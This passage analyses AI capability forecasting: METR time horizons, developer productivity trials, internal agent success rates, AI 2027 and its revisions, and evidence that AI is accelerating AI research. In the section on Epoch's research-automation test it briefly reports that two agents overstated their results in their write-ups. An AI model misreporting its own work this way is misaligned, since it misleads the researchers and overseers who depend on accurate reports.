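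One advantage of the horizon over training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index is that people can understand a threshold stated in its units. A forecaster might hold that AI will transform research once it can complete projects that take a person a month, or a year. No theory favours either threshold, but the choice makes fairly little difference at recent rates. A working year is about 12 times as long as a working month, which is 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the rate in the November update.

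The required success rate can matter more. For the imaginary agent above, the 50% horizon is 200 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of 7.7 doublings, or more than two years at the same rate. A forecaster who says only that AI needs a one-month horizon has therefore specified only half of the threshold. Whether 50% is enough depends on the job. A company can run an agent several times and keep the best result if the results are easy to check, as they usually are when a computer can test the code. Where an error does serious damage or is hard to notice, the 99% horizon is more relevant, but METR hasn't measured it and only expects that the trend would be similar.

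METR also acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, precisely specified and marked by a program, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has written down. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original paper, and their results fell substantially when METR later judged the whole product instead of running automatic tests. The November update found the same weakness in tasks that call for judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates far shorter horizons from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work. In June, METR couldn't put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, but thought that even this model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

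## From test scores to real work

Some impressive AI results depend on counting only part of the input, as does NIF's gain of 4.13, which excludes the electricity used to produce the laser light. In 2025 OpenAI compared seven models with human experts on tasks from the experts' own jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.1, came within a few percentage points of parity with the experts, and that the best models were about 100 times faster and cheaper. OpenAI acknowledged that these ratios exclude the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace needs.

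A simple calculation shows how much that omission can matter. Call the cost of an expert doing a task 1. With AI, someone first spends r on writing instructions and checking the result, and the model costs c. The result is good enough with probability p. Otherwise the expert does the whole task by hand. On average,

cost with AI = r + c + (1 − p)

If the model costs a hundredth as much as the expert (c = 0.01), checking takes a fifth of the normal time (r = 0.2) and half the results are acceptable (p = 0.5), the cost is 0.71, a saving of 29%, even though the model alone is 99% cheaper. Making the model free would save only one more percentage point, whereas raising p to 0.8 would bring the saving to 59%. Below p = 0.21, using the AI costs more than doing without it. The formula somewhat understates the saving, because experts can often repair a bad result instead of starting again.

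### Two trials with software developers

METR measured the net effect directly in a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. In terms of the formula, the time spent instructing, waiting and checking exceeded the time saved by about a fifth of a task's normal length.

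The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. That is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. But the trial tested only one generation of tools, on developers who knew their code unusually well and so had the least to gain.

METR then ran a follow-up with newer tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), recent models speed developers up materially, but the trial method can no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all normally take equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds every task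 that AI speeds up, the study will show a saving of zero.

Many developers now also run several agents at once. Someone who runs four agents for an hour may finish four tasks in that time, but each task is still recorded as taking an hour. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed, mainly because of the missing tasks. The 19% slowdown was a sound result for early 2025, but it was out of date within about a year.

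### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programmers who maintain a shared project review each proposed change before merging it into the main version. They may reject working code because it is hard to read, duplicates something or breaks the project's conventions. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, checks only whether a change passes automatic tests. VentureBeat, citing Stanford University's annual survey of AI, reported that the best scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year.

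In March 2026 METR published a study in which maintainers of projects in that benchmark reviewed AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work in response to reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would. Maintainers would probably reject fewer changes from an agent that could, but a benchmark score that looked near-perfect would still considerably overstate how much of its work they would accept.

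Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has since built FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark launched in October 2026 that grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Merge decisions are much closer to the outcome an employer cares about, though both companies sell coding tools.

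FrontierCode also illustrates a difference from fusion, where improving the plasma does nothing to help breed tritium. Once someone can score whether maintainers would accept a change, developers can train models to write acceptable changes more often, using the same methods that raised the earlier scores.

### Work without an answer key

For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that only a person can judge, where reinforcement learning is harder to use. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

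METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with the newer rating. The ratings are ordinal, so they don't give a rate of improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore have steep, well-measured trends for the checkable part of a job and hardly any trend for the rest.

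Scores also lag on tests that involve other people. On τ-bench, which has an agent talk with a simulated user while operating software, the leading models in the Stanford survey scored between 62.9% and 70.2%. Those models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are about a year old, so current models may do better.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published data on how coding agents perform on tasks from its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains the method. An AI classifier reads the records of each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

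OpenAI updated the method for a second report in November. The first two rows below show the success rates without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows are roughly calculated from those rates, using METR's type of curve and treating each band as a single task length in the middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

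| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In November, METR's tests put the 50% horizon of the best models at about 40 hours, which is 18 times the figure implied by OpenAI's October data.

The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. An overall horizon for "AI research" therefore depends heavily on how much of each kind of work the researchers give the agents.

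Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly concludes, in qualitative terms, that AI was automating some components of AI research with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating the research from end to end.

### Naam's ratios of 33 and 41

The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of data to attack METR's chart and the forecasts built on it. For models METR hasn't measured, forecasters can estimate a horizon from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since the two measures rise together. Naam compared such estimates with the companies' internal results at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times the internal ones, respectively.

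He also compared the internal results with the most capable model from any company as of 1 September. Its estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates support the first of these. The table's 16 minutes is close to 12, given how rough the calculation is. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 37% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be under 10 minutes, and at 33% it would be 24 minutes. The success rates in both bands are far from 80%, so the curve has to be extrapolated a long way. Naam's gap at OpenAI is therefore probably real, but its size could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

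It is harder to say what the gap means, because the two horizons measure different things.

OpenAI's figure counts only tasks that an agent finished without help. Nobody can step in during METR's tests, but a researcher at work may interrupt an agent after five minutes to save time or because they have changed the plan. The task then doesn't count as a success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so including those tasks more than doubles the success rate.

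Some of the tasks may also be impossible, as Naam's critics suggested. This matters more at an 80% success rate than at 50%. METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed or could complete, but OpenAI's researchers may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or describe a task too vaguely for anyone to succeed. If 15% of tasks are impossible at every length, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a quarter are impossible, no agent or human can have an 80% horizon. Nobody can tell how much of the shortfall is due to the agents without knowing how often the researchers would succeed at the same tasks.

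Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain a ratio of 33. ErnestScribbler found that a large systematic error would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR's contractors, who are new to the code, also take three times as long as OpenAI's own staff would, the two effects together would explain a ratio of about 7, leaving a factor of almost five unexplained.

Naam's comparison shows that a manager shouldn't take a 40-hour horizon to mean that a model can do a week's work unsupervised, though it doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the gap is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would delay reaching any threshold by about 18 months at the rate in METR's November update. That is a moderate correction to a forecast for the 2030s but a large one to a forecast for next year.

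Naam argues that the gap is growing every month, but the answer depends on the choice of success rate. In the table, the implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, while METR's trend would have multiplied it by almost four. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is only somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. People who trust a tool more tend to give it harder work, which lowers its success rate and could hide improvement in the agents. The evidence for a widening gap is suggestive at 80% and fairly weak at 50%.

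### Which gaps resemble fusion's

Reliability is the closest match, because neither a laser shot nor an agent's run reliably repeats the best result so far. In an example from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a chain of twenty steps succeeds 36% of the time when each step works 95% of the time. Raising each step to 99% brings the chain to 82%, so a small gain in per-step reliability can let an agent finish much longer jobs.

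The comparison with fusion is weaker for integration. Fusion engineers have to build a tritium system and a heat exchanger that don't yet exist at the required scale, while a company that adopts AI has to reorganise people, permissions and checks it already has. That can take years, but it needs no new physics, and companies can do it one task at a time.

AI's costs are easier to scale down than fusion's, because a customer can use a cheaper model or run fewer agents, whereas a tokamak has to be bought whole. Heavy use of agents is still expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median rate would come to $600,000, far more than most employers could pay for each member of staff.

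The biggest difference is that AI is useful long before it is reliable. A fusion plant that generates 46% of the electricity it needs has none to sell, but an agent that finishes 46% of its tasks saves time as long as checking them takes little time. Asked hypothetically, OpenAI's median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. These researchers work for a company that sells such agents, and they may overrate the help they get, as the developers in METR's first trial did. But the researchers' use of agents also suggests that they find them valuable. By mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday, and people usually run fewer agents when that effort is wasted.

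Some projects also seem to have gone well beyond the measured horizons. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, although that proof covered much more than most of Claude's do. Nobody timed people on the new proofs, so we can't calculate a horizon from them, but the whole project would have taken people far longer than 40 hours. The work was ideal for AI because a computer could check every proof.

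### How quickly use and profit have followed

An AI company can give a new model to every customer on the day it finishes testing, whereas a fusion company that demonstrates a working plant still has to build the next one. OpenAI's researchers used about $150 worth of agent time a day in early July and about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer, guesses that the jump began when they got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, one new model changed within weeks how an organisation worked. But the data centres that run the models take years to build, so limited computing power could still slow the spread.

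Use outside the company has also grown quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest among people who aren't software developers. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. These figures count what people asked for, and the internal success rates suggest that many of the longer requests failed or needed help. The researchers also found that use outside the company was lower and more uneven than inside it, where it was nearly universal.

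The numbers are smaller across the economy. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by more than a year's usual progress and METR's horizon grew several-fold.

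AI could be saving companies money even though the figure has stayed at 37%. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs equally, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. The survey also records only whether there was an effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1% to 10% would count the same both times. But forecasters who date transformative AI by its effect on the economy can't yet get a curve to extend from these surveys.

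## Thresholds for transformative AI and the dates read off from trends

Most forecasters of transformative AI extend a capability trend to a threshold they choose themselves. There is no theory for setting that threshold, and the choice can move the forecast date by years.

### From a 40-hour horizon to a date

In November 2026 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. The wait until models reach a threshold is again the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, log₂(threshold ÷ 40 hours). The table uses doubling times of 3.6 months, which Kinniment and colleagues found, and seven months, which METR first reported in 2025. A work-month is 167 hours and a work-year is 2,000 hours.

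| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work-year | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 125 work-years | 12.6 | 45 months | 88 months |

The six dates run from mid-2027 to early 2034, although all start from the same measurement. At the faster rate, the choice of threshold moves the date by more than three years. The choice of doubling time moves the date for the work-month threshold by only seven months, but it moves the date for the 125-work-year threshold by three and a half years, because an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling and the higher threshold takes more doublings to reach.

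The forecaster also has to pick a success rate. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as it was for the imaginary agent above, requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the faster rate. Naam's 33-fold gap between test results and office work would add another 18 months.

The growth rate could also change. *METR Time Horizons* describes a scenario in which growth slows to one doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, also thought growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He reasoned that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and couldn't keep expanding it at that pace once it took up most of their training compute. Eleven months later, the doubling time was still under four months.

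### How *AI 2027* set its thresholds

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The team's median forecast was never 2027. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and that readers might think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

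The team supported the story with simulations of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They defined this as an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. Because this definition describes an outcome, the forecasters had to convert it into a time horizon. Nikola Jurkovic put the necessary 80% horizon at 1.5 months. Eli Lifland put it at ten years, partly to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work.

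In one version of the simulation, the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months. They gave about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings on that curve is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

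As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite on that date.

| Threshold | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Any finite length | No upper limit | Under 45 months |

These waits leave out two steps in the simulation. One shortened the wait because AI would help with research, and the other added a few months for the new coder to become cheap. Even so, the waits show that a superexponential forecast depends mostly on the assumed 10%, and little on the threshold or even the present horizon. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months on the exponential curve but less than eight on the superexponential one.

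### titotal's critique and the replies

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the code in mid-2025 and made this his main objection. The team had chosen 10% without explaining why or giving an uncertainty range, though it was among the most influential numbers in the model. After the date at which the horizon becomes infinite, the formula returns meaningless complex numbers. One reader shortened the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

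titotal also found the arguments for the curve weak. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. He replied that this would make progress look faster than it was, since older models had spent longer waiting for release. Another was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. He doubted that this held for people, and doubted it more for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

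Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and a revised version of the model replaced the fixed 10% with a range. He still disagreed with titotal about method. The team's main defence of the curve is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and its horizon will then be infinite, so the trend must reach infinity at some finite date.

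That is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually. But many curves reach infinity, some in 2028 and others in 2060, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another. The choice still mattered in the team's next model, where Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation moved from 2029 to 2034 when he replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one and kept his other settings.

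### Five years' delay from a better model

The next model, the AI Futures Model, appeared in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's trend to a chosen horizon, calculates the effective compute needed to reach it, then simulates how computing power, staff and help from AI itself would raise effective compute. Its second milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

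With Lifland's median settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted full coding automation in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model predicted it in December 2031, about five years after the superexponential date. The team broke down that five-year delay as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
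| New estimates of the model's settings, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

The biggest change corrected a mistaken assumption in the old model that if AI made research twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and each later improvement takes more work. The team also found a bug in the old model's estimate of AI's help at intermediate stages.

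Only about seven months of the five years came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the team expected. The rest came from the forecasters rethinking the same facts. The revision was an improvement, and they published it openly, but it shows how little METR's measurements had constrained the original date. In fusion, physicists have had no reason to move the ignition threshold since the 1950s.

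### Thresholds that moved in 2026

The dates came forward again within four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the shift came from new data. METR's revised tasks and newer models both pointed to faster growth, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. The cut may have been sensible, but revising the threshold in response to a new model shows that it wasn't known in advance.

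Cotra revised her forecasts because of the same model, Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once. In January, her median forecast was a 24-hour horizon. Within weeks, she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. November's measurement was about 40 hours, so her first median was too low and her revised guess looks too high, though METR changed its tasks in between. She had also once estimated a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Others had persuaded her that this was a bit high, but she returned to it after seeing Opus 4.6's results.

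Cotra questioned the threshold itself. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but teams routinely split a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. If AI managers could split projects that well, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to carry out projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people who see only their own piece miss things, and dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months. Both thresholds are reasonable, but 80 hours is one doubling away from the present 50% horizon, while Lifland's ten years is nine.

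By August the AI Futures Project had lost some of its own confidence in horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

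wait = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Reaching that threshold takes log₂(19), or 4.2 doublings, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The threshold is now in units that relate directly to the outcome, and errors in it shift the date less. Raising it to 32, the value in the full model, delays the date by less than four months.

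The weakest input is now the present value of the uplift. METR's follow-up trial with developers gave an uplift as low as 1.04, which METR thinks is an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With the other settings unchanged, 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030 and 4 gives September 2027. The survey isn't reliable either, because developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

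Lifland and colleagues also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. They found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but the same three people chose the settings for all three methods. Their own median dates for the Automated Coder were further apart than the methods' dates. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2070.

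### The feedback that fusion lacked

AI models write code and run experiments for the people who train their successors, so AI progress can speed itself up, whereas a better plasma doesn't help anyone build the next tokamak faster. If this feedback in AI is large, extending past trends will give dates that are too late.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated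 Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period includes most of the acceleration that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. This estimate of Anthropic's pace comes mainly from AECI, the company's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI also covers unreleased models.

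| Estimate | Progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

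Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what it had to leave out, so the report is much better than a company's unsupported word. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says can plausibly be read in several ways.

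The claim of a doubling compares two slopes, so it also needs an index with equal steps. Nobody has shown that AECI or the public index has them. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The later estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, even though the policy depends on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the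 company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Other lines through the same points

Much of the rise in AECI came with Claude Mythos Preview, which by Anthropic's figures was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, was only 1 point above that trend. So a critic could say that Anthropic made one big jump and then continued at its old rate.

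Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives several possible causes for the jump. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and may simply have caught up. It may also have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost customers about five times as much, and it couldn't repeat such an increase every few months. Or AI may have been learning general skills that help on all long tasks, in which case fast progress could continue even without AI helping with research. Todd did not think the jump came from AI speeding up AI research.

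METR's newer data are hard to explain by a jump alone. The released models might fit that explanation, but the unreleased ones don't, because their results continue to rise faster than the old trend after Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) points this out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement).

However, a jump followed by a smaller acceleration fits well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to start using Mythos, raised this to 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double the old rate. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and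 one of them called it the biggest factor.

These alternatives weaken the estimate of 2 but don't remove the acceleration. Including all developers weakens it further, to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A forecaster should probably use roughly 1.5 to 2 for Anthropic and be less sure about the rest of the industry.

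### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
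2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose both matter equally, so that output is proportional to √labour × √compute. With no extra compute, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10.

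With a tenfold uplift in this sense, it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine assistants, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her result.

The chain also magnifies any error at its start. The next table applies the chain's first two steps to different overall speed-ups, using the earlier central growth rates of fivefold a year for training compute and sixfold a year for algorithms.

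| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Speed-up needed in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.7 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 23 |

METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3, so the evidence is compatible with anything from 2.5 to 23 even before the third step. The square in the second step is also an assumption. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, tripling the output would take only about five times the labour. The first step assumes that AECI points measure effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Cotra calls her figure of 10 very uncertain, and the staff's figure of 12 supports it only weakly, because it is just their own estimate.

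Her qualitative conclusion is more secure. Speeding up research overall by a given factor requires speeding up labour by a larger factor, unless labour is almost the only thing that limits research.

### A test of AI working alone

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach if any large part of a researcher's work stays slow. If AI made four fifths of that work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the researcher would be only five times as fast. To be ten times as fast, researchers would need substantial help with at least nine tenths of their work, which presumably includes deciding what to try.

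Epoch AI tested that part directly in an evaluation described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to invent a training technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique.

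This is one technique, and it was hard to match because researchers publish the ideas that worked. The agents were competing with a success selected from many people's attempts. The result still suggests that in the summer of 2026 AI could not replace the person who comes up with the idea.

This finding is compatible with METR's. An agent that needs a person to choose the experiment and check the conclusion can still save that person weeks of coding. Anthropic's staff also use internal models stronger than those tested. But the test makes a tenfold uplift harder to believe than a threefold one. It also measures something closer to the threshold forecasters care about, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to choose its own experiments.

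### Forecasts since METR's report

Hardly anyone had predicted a speed-up this large. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project converts METR's estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November.

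The team revised its dates within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define it as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the researcher:

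| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's speed-up | February 2027 |

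The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on the same evidence from one company. Keeping only the runs that match an observation is a normal way to update a model, but the observation used for the last row had looked very unlikely. Either the world is on one of the model's rare fast paths, or the model has an error that also affects its later predictions. The team looked for such an error and reached no firm conclusion. When the team also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

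Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not all as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He warns that people often compare dates for different events, such as the arrival of a capability, its effect on the physical world and the moment when humans can no longer change course.

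The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually good record of how its forecasters' timelines have changed. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 at the end of 2022. His median had moved back to December 2030 by January 2026, before the latest revisions brought his dates forward again. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035. Fusion forecasts mostly moved later as the years passed, whereas these have moved both earlier and later, and by more years than passed between forecasts.

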